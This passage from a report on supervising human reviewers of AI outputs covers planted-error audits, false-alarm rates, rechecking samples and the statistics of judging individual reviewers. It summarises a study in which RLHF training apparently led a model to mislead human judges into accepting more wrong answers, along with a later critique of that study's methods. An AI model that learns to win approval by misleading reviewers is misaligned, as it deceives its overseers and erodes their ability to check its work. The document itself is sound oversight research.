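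Planted errors could become outdated as a model changes. In an invented example, a model makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90 percent of one kind and 30 percent of the other, or 60 percent overall. Training then removes nine tenths of the first kind and none of the second. Reviewers now catch only about 35 percent of the model's errors, but they still catch 60 percent of planted errors that follow the old mixture. Their false-alarm rate need not change. Reviewers miss slightly fewer errors in total, but a supervisor who relies on the planted errors would greatly overestimate the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch.

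The best-known experimental evidence for this problem is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained to win human approval. In one experiment, on questions about long stories, people accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it, although the model was not noticeably more accurate.

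Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the original study's training. The original researchers had shortened the stories so much that nearly nine in ten examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward only how persuasive an answer sounded. With full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is still uncertain how strongly that incentive affects the errors in current AI outputs, so supervisors should keep checking that planted errors resemble recent real ones.

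### What a combined scheme would record

A combined scheme would record the verdict on each item, the time spent, the reviewer's stated reason, and whether the item was ordinary, contained a planted error or was known to be sound. Someone would then classify each report as a real error, a reasonable query or a groundless query.

Requiring a reviewer to state a reason for each flag makes random flagging harder, because the reviewer must name a specific problem. Checking the reasons also reveals when a reviewer flagged faulty work without finding the actual fault. In Mahmud's study, one model rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent of them.

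The scheme would need to record both the hit rate on planted errors and the false-alarm rate, as *EduPanel* (2026) did. Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of the cases with a planted error, so the scheme should also record what reviewers do about a problem they notice.

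Finally, colleagues would recheck a random sample of approved outputs to see whether reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. Combining samples from across a team makes this practical. If 1 percent of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 80 percent of these, 4,000 approved outputs should contain about 8 missed errors. If reviewers catch only half, there should be about 21. Any errors the colleagues overlooked would make the reviewers seem better than they are.

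### Decisions about a person

Unusual results will occur by chance if the supervisor looks often enough. In a working year of 250 days, a reviewer who is always attentive and sees 150 sound outputs and three planted errors a day would make no false reports on about 12 days and miss all three planted errors on about two days. Both would happen on the same day only about once in ten years.

| Evidence | How often an attentive reviewer would produce it | Reasonable response |
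|---|---|---|
| No false reports on 150 sound outputs | 4.8% | Plant a few more errors |
| Three planted errors missed in a row | 0.8% | Suggest a break and recheck that stretch of work |
| At most 34 of 50 planted errors caught | 3% | Talk to the reviewer and recheck more of their approvals |
| A poor hit rate on about 175 planted errors, confirmed by a separate test | Depends on the standard | Require retraining |

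The figure of 175 planted errors assumes that reviewers' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. On that assumption, the scores would reach a reliability of 0.8 with 175 planted errors, the minimum reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend for decisions with consequences for a person. With 50 planted errors, the reliability would be only about 0.5.

Burnside and colleagues faced the same problem with mammogram readers. They suggest classifying a reader's performance as adequate, inadequate or uncertain, and collecting more data when it is uncertain. For a typical American reader, 120 mammograms are enough to establish that the recall rate is not too high, but it takes 2,770 to establish that the cancer detection rate is adequate. Two of the four radiologists they studied had a year in which their detection rate fell below the standard, yet all four clearly met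 it over three years. Burnside and colleagues also suggest giving readers who may be underperforming a follow-up test with more cancers than usual.

Giving guidance to a reviewer who reports too much is one decision that false reports can justify fairly quickly. A reviewer who wrongly reports 5 percent of sound outputs would average 50 false reports per 1,000, far more than the usual 20. The supervisor would first need to check that this reviewer's outputs were no more confusing than everyone else's and that most of the reports were not reasonable queries.

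Ranking good reviewers would take far more data. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors from one who catches 75 percent, the supervisor would need to show each of them about 1,100 planted errors. If one output in 20 contained a planted error, each would have to review about 22,000 outputs.
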